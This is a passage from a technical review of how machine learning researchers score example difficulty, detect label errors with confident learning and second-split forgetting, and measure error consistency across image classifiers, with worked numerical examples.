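The second term comes from a *null model*, which is trained on the same labels with blank inputs and so can learn only how common each label is. The method therefore requires two trained models. The result is in bits, and a low or negative value marks a hard example.

Subtracting the null model matters when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose 95% of patches are normal and 5% contain tumour. If a classifier gives a normal patch a probability of 0.90 for its true label, the patch scores −0.08 bits, because the null model gives that label a slightly higher probability, 0.95. A tumour patch scores 3.3 bits even if the classifier gives its true label a probability of only 0.50, because the null model gives that label 0.05. When the labels are equally common, the null term is the same for every example, so the ranking depends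 only on the classifier's probability for the true label.

### Three patches scored by six methods

These definitions sound similar but can produce different orders. Suppose a network learns to label tissue patches "tumour" or "normal", the two labels are equally common, and three patches get these invented probabilities for their true label:

| Patch | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
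|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With two labels, the answer is right when the probability exceeds 0.5, the error norm is $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$, and the difference between the logits is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The scores come out as follows:

| Score | A | B | C | Hardest to easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
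| Forgetting events | 0 | 2 | Never learned | C, B, A |
| Share of epochs with a right answer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | C, A, B |
| Error norm at epoch 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.06 | A, C, B |
| Area under the margin | 0.56 | 0.35 | −1.45 | C, B, A |
| Mean true-label probability | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.20 | C, A, B |
| Usable information after epoch 5 (bits) | 0.99 | 0.58 | −2.32 | C, B, A |

Patch A is hardest by the error norm because the network had not yet learned it at epoch 2. By epoch 5, it is the patch the network classifies with the most confidence. A and B also swap ranks between the mean probability and the area under the margin, because raising A's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds little to the mean but more than doubles the difference between the logits, from 2.2 to 4.6.

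The data-map variability is 0.132 for A, 0.019 for B and 0.005 for C, so A appears the most ambiguous even though the network learned it steadily. Data-IQ gives 0.118, 0.225 and 0.155, which makes B the most ambiguous. Five of the six scores in the table rank C as hardest, but the forgetting score does so only because of the special rule for examples that are never learned. Without that rule, C would tie with A as the easiest.

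### Which kinds of hardness the scores detect

Seedat and colleagues tested 13 scoring methods against the kinds of hardness in their taxonomy. Earlier evaluations had mostly shown pictures of high-scoring examples, or removed such examples and measured the effect on accuracy. Seedat and colleagues started with two image datasets that have very few wrong labels, made a known share of the examples hard, and checked whether each method ranked those examples above the rest. They covered eight types of hardness (nine if mislabelling a digit as its numerical neighbour counts separately), two networks, three random seeds and several proportions of hard examples, more than 14,000 setups in all.

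Seedat and colleagues mainly used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many flagged examples are truly hard as the threshold moves. The methods did much better on uniformly random label errors and far-OOD images than on mislabelling that depends on the picture, such as a car labelled as a truck, or on atypical images, which were made by shifting or enlarging ordinary ones. This is a practical problem because label errors in real datasets are rarely uniform, and auditors often want to find rare views.

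A random ranking scores higher on this measure when hard examples are more common, which complicates the comparison. Seedat and colleagues made 10% to 50% of the examples hard in the mislabelling tests but only 5% to 25% in the atypical tests. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the far-OOD tests used the same low range and were still easy.

Data maps, Data-IQ and the area under the margin, which all track the network's outputs during training, were the best general-purpose methods. Gradient-based scores did well when few examples were hard but fell behind as the share of hard examples grew. All methods became less reliable as that share approached one half, because hard examples no longer stood out from the rest. Differences between methods of the same family were not statistically significant, so the choice between data maps and Data-IQ, for example, matters less than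 the choice of family.

*Prototypicality*, the distance between an example's features and the average features of its class, performed very well on mislabelling that depends on the picture. Seedat and colleagues nevertheless recommend distance-based methods mainly for changes in the inputs, not for wrong labels. Their recommendation is hard to reconcile with this result, and a team that expects confusions between similar classes has good reason to try prototypicality.

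The main findings held on chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked. Stronger changes also raised the scores. Every method tested rated images enlarged tenfold as harder than images enlarged twofold.

The benchmark has a limitation similar to that of outlier labels in OOD detection. It counts every altered example as hard, whether or not the network found it difficult. A network may learn an enlarged digit as readily as an ordinary one, and a low difficulty score would then be accurate but count as a miss. The poor results on atypical images may therefore be partly due to images that were never hard. Examples with changed labels don't have this problem, because the new label contradicts the image unless the image was ambiguous to begin with.

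### How much the ranking depends on the training run

A network's random starting weights and the order of its training data affect every score that depends on training. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.89 between forgetting counts from two runs, and 0.976 between totals from two sets of five runs. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues show that rankings can differ considerably between runs even with correlations this high.

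They trained 40 copies of one network on CIFAR-10 and computed the main scores for every training image. When they compared average scores from two separate sets of five runs, the typical image's rank differed by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000, depending on the score. When they split the images into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% changed sides. Scores generally varied more between runs for difficult examples than for easy ones, so they tend to be least reliable for the examples people most want to find.

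These results are compatible with high correlations. If every image in a large dataset moved up or down the ranking by 5% of the ranking's length, the rank correlation would still be about 0.985. A correlation near 1 is good enough for deciding which half of a dataset to keep, but it is weak evidence that a particular image is among the hundred hardest.

Averaging over more runs reduces random error, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. Averaging different scores is not a substitute for more runs. Kwok and colleagues found that about 85% of the variation between their scores followed a single direction, to which all the scores contributed almost equally, and they interpret this as a shared notion of difficulty. When they used this common component as a score, its ranking was about as unstable as those of the individual scores were on average.

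Whether difficulty scores transfer between architectures also depends on how much precision is needed. Paul and colleagues used error norms from one network to prune the training data of another and concluded that the ranking was a property of the dataset. Seedat and colleagues got similar rankings from a small network and a much larger one, and from 10 and 20 epochs of training. But Kwok and colleagues found statistically significant differences between architectures in the difficulty of many individual images. The scores of eight well-chosen images were usually enough to tell perfectly which of two architectures had produced them. Someone who wants to discard easy data can therefore use scores from a network that needs less compute, while someone auditing a particular classifier should compute them with its own architecture.

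Some of the apparent variation between runs can come from the measurement itself. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studies difficulty labels for problems used to train language models, where the label depends on how many sampled answers are correct. Drawing new sets of 32 answers from the same trained model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between separately trained models. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same input, so this figure doesn't apply to classifiers. A similar problem can still arise if a score relies on a few checks during training or on randomly cropped or distorted images. Repeating the measurement on one saved network would show how much of the variation comes from the measurement.

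### Scoring inputs that have no label

Almost all the scores above compare an answer with a label. Many also require the example to have been part of the training data, so a new input has no score of this kind even if someone labels it. (Meng and colleagues' version of prediction depth is an exception, because it uses only the network's answer.)

One way around this is to train a second model to predict difficulty. Developers take labelled examples that the classifier did not train on and measure its error on each. They then fit a model that predicts this error from quantities that don't depend on the example's label, so it can also score new inputs. Smith and colleagues predicted instance hardness from their overlap measures with a correlation of 0.89 on the main datasets and 0.73 on the seven others. But most of those measures use the example's own label, so their model can't directly score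 unlabelled inputs.

Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data*, apply the idea to gradient-boosted trees, a common method for data in tables. Such a model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. For an input $x$, the running total after each tree forms a trajectory:

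$$\mathbf{t}(x) = [F_1(x), F_2(x), \dots, F_T(x)]$$

In classification, $F_t(x)$ is the log-odds of one of the two labels after $t$ trees, so a change of sign means the predicted label has changed. The finished model produces this trajectory for any input, so no training history is needed. Lavi and colleagues summarise the trajectory by its spread, its number of sign changes, its longest stretch in one direction and how much it still moves near the end. A regression model predicts the error from these features, and the final step converts the prediction to a rank between 0 and 1. Inputs whose totals keep swinging should score high, while those whose totals climb smoothly should score low.

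They tested the score on nine classification datasets, with separate data for training the trees, fitting the difficulty model and measuring the result. The table compares its average correlation with held-out error to that of *dynamic instance hardness*, the best of the other scores they tried:

| Trees | Rank correlation, trajectory score | Rank correlation, dynamic instance hardness | Linear correlation, trajectory score | Linear correlation, dynamic instance hardness |
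|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 300 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The trajectory score is clearly better by rank correlation but worse by linear correlation. Lavi and colleagues prefer rank correlation because they designed the score for ranking. The score was less successful when the trees predicted numbers instead of classes, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.43, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for the disagreement among the trees of a random forest.

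A score can have a high rank correlation with error without finding mistakes. Most answers are right, and the error on a right answer is smaller when the classifier is more confident. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 inputs right and is more confident on its five wrong answers than on any of the others. A score that ranks inputs from most to least confident would order all 95 right answers perfectly and put the five mistakes at the easy end. Its rank correlation with the error would still be about 0.71, but its AUROC for detecting mistakes would be 0. Linear correlation gives more weight to large errors, so its low values in the table are a reason for caution, although they are partly due to the final conversion to ranks, which spreads the scores evenly while most errors are small. An AUROC on right and wrong answers would measure more directly whether the score finds mistakes.

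The reported correlations may also depend on labels. Lavi and colleagues describe an optional second trajectory that follows the prediction error after each tree, which requires the true label. Their description of the settings does not make clear whether they included it in these experiments. If they did, the score used information about the error it was meant to predict.

Lavi and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when labels are randomly wrong. If a mislabelled row resembles many correctly labelled ones, the trees' predictions may move steadily towards the correct answer and produce a smooth trajectory. The row then gets an easy score, even though its recorded error is large. Forgetting counts, by contrast, tend to rank such rows as hard. A label-free score is therefore poor at finding wrong labels, and it will learn misleading patterns from any wrong labels in the data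 used to fit it.

Researchers can use such a score to choose which unlabelled inputs to label next. When Lavi and colleagues selected rows mainly by difficulty, their classifiers improved slowly at first but later reached the lowest log-loss, an error measure based on predicted probabilities. They included representative rows throughout to avoid concentrating on outliers and borderline cases.

### Combining seven scores on prostate tissue

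Oh and colleagues used difficulty scores to investigate why a standard network detected tumours less accurately in infrared images of prostate tissue than in stained ones. They photographed tissue sections with the standard pathology stain and scanned the same sections with an infrared microscope, which records chemical information in ten channels. The network reached 83.9% test accuracy on the stained images but only 76.4% on the infrared ones. This gap was puzzling because models could convert the infrared images into realistic stained images, so the infrared data contained most of the visual information in the stain.

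To find out how the networks handled hard examples, Oh and colleagues computed seven scores for each image tile: learning speed, forgetting events, area under the margin, error norm, prediction depth, the variance of gradients during training, and distance from typical examples of each class. They converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher meant harder, then averaged the seven. They combined the scores because each captures a different aspect of difficulty, and a single score might mostly select one subgroup of tiles.

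The second reason is stronger. Five of the seven scores track the network's training history, and the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that such scores largely share one dimension. Averaging can reduce the effect of one formula's quirks, such as its special treatment of never-learned examples. But it also gives extra weight to whatever the correlated scores have in common, and it cannot remove randomness they share because they come from the same run.

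Oh and colleagues then removed colour, texture or shape from the images and measured how much the predictions changed. On easy tiles, both networks relied heavily on colour and broad patterns. On harder tiles, the network for stained images made more use of texture and fine detail, but the infrared network still depended mainly on colour, which in these images means the chemical signal. They also retrained the infrared network on tiles in which each of the ten channels was averaged to a single value, and its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. They argue that the chemical signal alone is enough to classify most tiles correctly, so the network gains little in training from learning the shapes needed for the rest. Consistent with this, the infrared network was much worse than the stained-image network at detecting tumours that filled only a small part of a tile.

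Removing the hardest 5% of training tiles also left the stained-image network's test accuracy fairly stable but raised the infrared network's by 2.4 percentage points. Oh and colleagues infer that the infrared network had learned misleading patterns to fit its hard examples, then applied those patterns to other tiles. This interpretation is plausible, but the dataset covers only 14 patients, and accuracy varied considerably between the 15 ways of dividing them into training and test groups.

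Giving hard examples more weight helped too. Oh and colleagues trained one infrared network, doubled the weight of the examples it misclassified, and trained a second network from scratch. This raised test accuracy from 76.4% to 80.4%, still below the result for stained images. Both removing and emphasising hard examples improved accuracy, which suggests that some hard tiles helped the network learn useful features while others harmed its training.

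The labels may have contributed to the difference between the networks, because the experts assigned them from the stained images. A tile can then score as hard for the infrared network when its chemistry suggests a different label than its appearance does. About 6% of the tiles were classified correctly only by the infrared networks, and Oh and colleagues describe these as regions that the stained image alone could not resolve.

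## Separating hard examples from wrong or ambiguous labels

An example can score as hard because its label is wrong or because more than one label fits, and the classifier isn't clearly at fault in either case. Such examples matter more as classifiers improve, because they make up a larger share of the apparent errors. Suppose 3% of a test set's labels are wrong and the classifier gives the true class for all of those images. If it errs on 5% of the correctly labelled images, label errors account for 38% of its apparent errors, and that share rises to 76% if it errs on only 1%.

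A label error rate of 3% is realistic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a standard set of handwritten digits to 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of five reviewers agreed with it, so the figures include some images with several valid labels and some on which the reviewers could not agree. Reviewers checked only the images that a method called confident learning had selected.

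### Confident learning, step by step

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for label errors using only the recorded labels and a classifier's probabilities.

The probabilities must come from a model that did not train on the example, because a network can memorise a wrong label and then give it a high probability. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) gives this overconfidence as the reason for the precaution. The usual solution is to split the data into four parts, train on three, predict labels for the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction.

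Each class $j$ then gets its own threshold, the average probability of $j$ among the $n_j$ examples that carry the label $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p_j(x)$$

The method counts an example as likely to belong to class $j$ if $p_j(x) \geq t_j$. If several classes pass their thresholds, the most probable one wins, and if none does, the example stays out of the count. The method flags every example whose likely class differs from its label. Here are eight invented tissue patches:

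| Patch | Given label | P(tumour) | P(normal) | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tumour | 0.95 | 0.05 | Tumour |
| B | Tumour | 0.90 | 0.10 | Tumour |
| C | Tumour | 0.75 | 0.25 | Tumour |
| D | Tumour | 0.20 | 0.80 | Normal (flagged) |
| E | Normal | 0.05 | 0.95 | Normal |
| F | Normal | 0.10 | 0.90 | Normal |
| G | Normal | 0.60 | 0.40 | Not counted |
| H | Normal | 0.85 | 0.15 | Tumour (flagged) |

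The threshold for "tumour" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.20, which is 0.70. The threshold for "normal" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15, which is 0.60. The counts are:

| Given label | Likely tumour | Likely normal |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 3 | 1 |
| Normal | 1 | 2 |

The classifier predicts "tumour" for patch G, which contradicts the patch's label, but its confidence of 0.60 is below the tumour threshold, so the patch is not flagged. Class thresholds are most useful when the classifier is much more confident about some classes than others.

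The method estimates the total number of label errors by scaling each row to the number of examples with that label. Only three of the four patches labeled "normal" were counted, so that row's one likely swap becomes 1.33, and the estimate for the whole table is 2.33 errors among eight labels. Reviewers can start with the examples whose own label's probability is furthest below that of the best alternative. The difference is −0.70 for H and −0.60 for D, so H comes first.

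H might still be correctly labelled, because every number in the table would be the same if H showed normal but inflamed tissue that the classifier mistakes for tumour. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find label errors exactly, but the proof assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It also assumes that errors in the predicted probabilities never move them across a threshold, and a confident systematic error by the classifier breaks that assumption.

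On CIFAR-10 with 20% or 40% of the labels deliberately changed, the main version of the method caught 84% to 91% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 78% of its flags were correct. False alarms were more common with real labels. In the study of ten test sets, reviewers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. The false alarms included a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a runway seen from inside a cockpit, labeled "airplane". Someone auditing a classifier would want to keep such images, because they are valid and the classifier gets them wrong.

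The method also misses many errors. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine about one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class. They found label problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, the overall error rate is probably nearer 20% than 5.8%. Many of the missed problems were images with two valid labels. Among images with one clearly better label, the experts' rates still imply about 1,400 unflagged cases and about 960 flagged ones.

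### When label errors depend on the input

Label errors can depend on the true class alone (*class-dependent*) or also on the individual input (*input-dependent*). *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which people are more likely to mislabel than a clear one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) considers the input-dependent kind a better model of real annotation errors.

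Blur makes an image harder for both the annotator and the classifier, so difficulty and label errors often occur together. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) demonstrates this by degrading small photographs and images of digits step by step, making them harder to classify until a different label becomes the most plausible. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) repeated a simulated labelling process ten times on graph data. Errors that depended only on the class were spread evenly across its examples, while errors that depended on the input recurred on the same examples, which were also the ones the model was most uncertain about.

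A classifier can also learn such errors. If annotators usually call blurred normal patches "tumour", the classifier learns to do the same, so its predictions match the wrong labels and confident learning does not flag them. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this when they ranked 34 ImageNet classifiers on test images whose labels reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original wrong labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from how they chose the images, because a ResNet-50 had proposed the corrections that reviewers accepted, which favours similar networks.

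### Filtering out wrong labels while keeping hard examples

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, built datasets in which they controlled both difficulty and label errors. They started from a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and made some classes harder in one of three ways:

- they kept fewer images of the class, down to a sixteenth as many;
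- they kept more distinct images of it, while easier classes had many altered copies of a few images;
- they changed the pixels slightly to move images towards the border with another class, without changing the answer of an accurate reference model.

They then replaced up to 40% of the labels in some classes with random ones. Harder examples and examples from classes with more wrong labels both had higher loss (the training error) and lower confidence, so neither loss nor confidence could separate the two groups.

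A version of prototypicality, the distance from an example's features to the average for its label, worked better. Forouzesh and Thiran measure it when the network first reaches 50% training accuracy. In their datasets, this distance grew with the rate of wrong labels but did not grow with difficulty. Their filter combines it with the share of epochs in which the network's answer matched the label. It fits three overlapping clusters to the two numbers and discards the cluster with large distances and few matching answers. The table gives the share of wrong labels each filter caught, followed by the share of the hardest correctly labelled examples it kept:

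| Filter | Few images | Varied images | Near the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the margin, cut at the median | 86% / 0.1% | 90% / 37% | 99% / 51% |
| Total loss during training, two clusters or more | 52% / 12% | 63% / 69% | 97% / 70% |
| Distance and matching answers, three clusters | 46% / 61% | 43% / 68% | 68% / 77% |

The new filter is the only one of the three that keeps most of the hard examples in every dataset, but it misses from a third to more than half of the wrong labels. Total loss did better on varied images. The comparison also puts the area under the margin at a disadvantage, because a cut at the median discards half of the data when only 20% of the labels are wrong.

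This problem is easier when labels are changed at random. A dog randomly labeled "teapot" has features far from those of teapots, but a blurred car that annotators mistook for a truck may have features close to those of trucks, so the filter would probably keep it. The filter could also remove an unusual but correctly labeled image, such as the view from the cockpit, because its features are far from those typical of its class. Seedat and colleagues got good results with prototypicality, but these don't show whether it can handle such cases, because they gave the label "truck" to ordinary cars, which still look like cars.

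On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators mislabeled about 9% of the images, the new filter estimated the error rate at 10%. A network trained on the data it kept reached 89.9% accuracy, the highest among seven filters but only slightly above the runner-up's 89.4%. Nobody knows which of those images were hard, so this test can't show how many hard examples the filter kept.

### Second-split forgetting

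Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use a different signal. They divide the training data into two halves, train a network on the first half until it gets every label there right, and then continue training on the second half alone. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the network's answer for a first-half example after $t$ epochs on the second half, the forgetting time is

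$$\text{SSFT}(x,y) = \min\{t^* : \hat{y}_t \neq y \text{ for all } t \geq t^*\}$$

The network forgets mislabelled examples quickly, because the second half of the data contains many similar examples with the correct label. It forgets rare examples slowly, because the second half contains few similar examples that would change its predictions on them. In a simulation, it never forgot examples from groups that were common but hard to learn. The forgetting events of Toneva and colleagues instead occur while the network is still training on the example.

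With 10% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, forgetting time detected the changes with an AUROC of 0.94. The time at which the network permanently learned an example scored 0.74, and the number of forgetting events scored 0.58. But the average probability of the recorded label during ordinary training scored slightly higher than forgetting time, at 0.95. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, forgetting time scored 0.87 and the share of epochs with a matching answer scored 0.90. Combining the learning and forgetting ranks scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, so forgetting time is most useful when combined with other scores.

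A network may quickly forget an example even when its label is correct. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to separate horses from airplanes, it soon forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The labels were correct, but the network had been relying on the background. Quickly forgotten images can therefore help reveal systematic errors, and deleting them would remove that evidence.

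The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low in the second stage, the network forgets nothing, and if it is too high, the network may forget almost everything. In the tests with known label errors, the errors were random, and the theory assumes that the second half has no label errors. If annotators made the same mistake on blurred cars in both halves, the second half would reinforce the wrong label, and the network might never forget it.

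### Asking many people

Repeated human labels can show whether an image has one clear answer. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 labels from 2,571 people for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 47 to 63 labels per image. They published the full distribution of labels for each image as CIFAR-10H.

Suppose a classifier predicts "dog" for three images whose official label is "cat". If 49 of 51 people say "cat" for one image, the classifier is wrong. If 27 say "cat" and 24 say "dog", the image is ambiguous. If only 3 say "cat", the label is probably wrong. Fifty answers are enough to tell these cases apart, since the standard error of a share is then at most 7 percentage points, compared with up to 22 points for five answers.

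Most CIFAR-10 images are clear: when *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computed an uncertainty score from these distributions, more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. It also found that as classifiers became more accurate, the images they still misclassified had higher human uncertainty. A good classifier's errors are therefore a poor sample for studying clear-cut mistakes.

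The distributions can also serve as training labels, which makes better use of an ambiguous image than forcing it into one class or deleting it. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on these distributions were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

When a task needs expertise, a large majority of annotators can still be wrong, and adding more untrained annotators probably won't help. Volkov and colleagues describe an ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" that actually shows a sidewinder. To most people, the two snakes look almost identical. They confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

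### What remains after relabelling

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top classifiers on part of ImageNet. Nearly half had been wrongly counted as mistakes, usually because the list of accepted labels was incomplete. But the reviewers judged 40% to be obviously wrong, so label problems did not account for all the errors.

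In their 2026 relabelling, Volkov and colleagues found no valid ImageNet class in 3.8% of the images and excluded them. (An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), put the figure at about 5%.) On the remaining images, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, but the accuracy of EVA-02, the best of the classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, barely changed, from 91.33% to 91.38%.

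EVA-02's accuracy is stable under the new labels, but the set of images that count as errors changes greatly. It made about 4,170 errors under the original labels. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for different groups of images imply that at least 1,390 of these answers were right under the new labels, and that EVA-02 repeated the original wrong label on at least 1,370 other images, which had counted as correct. About two thirds of its errors under the new labels fall on the 9% of images whose original label was wrong. Volkov and colleagues conclude that these images are difficult, and many surely are, but the repeated wrong labels suggest that EVA-02 also learned some of the dataset's mistakes.

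Collecting images because classifiers fail on them can concentrate label errors. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 and another model agreed on an ImageNet-A image, they contradicted its official label 14.8% of the time. For ImageNet images from the same classes, the two models contradicted the new labels 2.6% of the time when they agreed. Volkov and colleagues treat the difference as a lower bound on the additional label errors. That seems too strong for ImageNet-A, since two models may make the same mistake on images chosen to be difficult for models.

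The new labels can also be wrong. The annotators could see model predictions, which may have influenced them. In an earlier case study on difficult images, when GPT-4o's suggestion contradicted them, they accepted it at least in part about half of the time.

### Checking a list of worst examples

Someone with a list of a classifier's worst examples can save work by checking for the problems that affect many images first:

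1. Count the pairs of recorded and predicted labels. If one pair dominates, check the class definitions before the images. Confident learning found that ImageNet has two classes called "maillot", and that "bathtub" and "tub" are separate classes. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) likewise separates plainly wrong labels from confusions with a similar, broader or narrower class.
2. Rank the remaining examples by confident learning or another score that uses out-of-sample predictions. The rank should decide the order of review, and nobody should delete an example because of it.
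3. Ask several people to name every class that applies, with "none of these" as an option. Hide the recorded label and the prediction at first, so that neither influences the answer.
4. Correct the label if people agree on a different one, accept all the valid labels if there are several, and set aside images with no valid class. If people disagree, collect more answers and keep the distribution.
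5. Send specialised cases to experts. The experts who checked ImageNet spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd, and rejected both suggested labels more often.
6. Treat an example as a classifier error only if its label survives these checks, then test whether the error recurs in retrained models.

A random sample of the answers counted as correct is also worth reviewing, because when a classifier has learned the annotators' mistake, its answer matches the wrong label and the example never appears on the list of errors.

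## Testing whether different models make the same errors

Even when a check confirms an input's label, a model's error on that input may be an accident of one training run. To test this, researchers train or collect several models, give them the same labelled inputs, and record which inputs each model gets wrong. They then compare the overlap in errors with the overlap expected if the models erred independently.

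### Error consistency

Two accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated, because both are right most of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called *error consistency*:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if their errors were independent. The result is 1 if the models err on exactly the same inputs, 0 if their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less.

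Suppose models A and B are each right on 80% of 1,000 inputs, and are right or wrong together on 90% of them:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 750 | 50 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 |

The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so $\kappa$ = (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. B errs on 150 of the 200 inputs that A gets wrong, compared with an expected 40 if their errors were independent.

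Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that for two equally accurate models A and B, $\kappa$ can be interpreted as the proportion of inputs on which B would copy A's result, right or wrong, if it answered independently on the rest. A $\kappa$ of 0.69 therefore corresponds to copying on 69% of the inputs.

Unequal accuracies make $\kappa$ misleading. Suppose one model is 95% accurate, another is 70% accurate, and the weaker model repeats every one of the stronger model's mistakes. They agree on 75% of the inputs and would agree on 68% by chance, so $\kappa$ is only 0.22. The share of the stronger model's errors that the weaker one repeats is more informative for such a pair. It is 100% here and would be 30% by chance.

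Small test sets also make estimates of $\kappa$ imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. When they reanalysed two influential benchmarks, many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant, although the general gap between models and people remained.

Error consistency also ignores *which* wrong answer a model gives. If one model labels a wolf a dog and another labels it a sofa, the formula counts this as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) proposes a variant that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

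Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet networks with ten people on silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were. But $\kappa$ between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures, so the networks shared difficulties on those images that people did not have.

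### Thirteen variants of one network

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested how much a network's errors depend on the details of its training. They started from ResNet-18, a small standard image network, and usually changed one thing at a time, such as the random starting weights, the order of the training data, the batch size, the learning rate or the number of epochs. One variant used a different architecture, DenseNet-121, and another combined several changes. Accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images stayed between 65.9% and 71.5%.

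Error consistency was around 0.7 whatever they changed. A different architecture made about as little difference as allowing the tiny random variations that occur in a graphics processor's arithmetic. The table compares the results of thirteen variants with what one would expect if their errors were independent and all images were equally hard:

| Result on an image | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
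| All 13 networks right | 48.2% | 0.8% |
| All 13 networks wrong | 14.3% | 0.00003% |
| Some right, some wrong | 37.5% | 99.2% |

If the 13 networks, with an average accuracy of 68.9%, made errors independently, all of them would be correct on a fraction of about 0.008 of the images ($0.689^{13}$) and all would be wrong on about 0.0000003 ($0.311^{13}$). All 13 networks misclassified about 7,150 images, when the expected number under independence is effectively zero.

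Even the remaining disagreement may have little to do with the networks' designs. Two networks with 69% accuracy and a $\kappa$ of 0.7 differ on about 13% of the images. Meding and colleagues followed a single network through training and found that its result changed on an average of 12.4% of the images from one epoch to the next. That average includes early epochs, when the weights change quickly, so the figure for a nearly finished network is probably lower. Still, a list of errors from one saved network contains many that the same network would not have made an epoch earlier.

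Meding and colleagues then tested eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a highly compressed network, a network trained to resist deliberately altered images, and CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. On 46.0% of the images, at least ten of the eleven models were right, and on 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. The pattern is similar to that for the thirteen variants, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the count here allows one exception per image.

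### Hard images or shared training?

The independence calculation assumes that all images are equally hard. If 70% of images were easy for every competent model and 30% were impossible, all of these models would err on the same 30%, even if they had no learned quirks in common. Meding and colleagues think ImageNet is close to this extreme. They tried to reproduce the observed pattern of errors using independent models and several smooth distributions of difficulty, but none fitted. Reproducing it requires a distribution with many very easy and very hard images and fewer in between.

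They support this explanation with a dataset of random noise. Its 100 classes differ only in the standard deviation of their pixel values, which is 1 for class 1, 2 for class 2, and so on. Neighbouring classes become harder to tell apart as the standard deviation rises. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, classes 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart per pixel value, and classes 99 and 100 only 0.0001. This distance predicted each class's accuracy very well, and networks trained on the noise agreed with one another about as strongly as those trained on ImageNet. Differences in difficulty are therefore enough to produce high error consistency.

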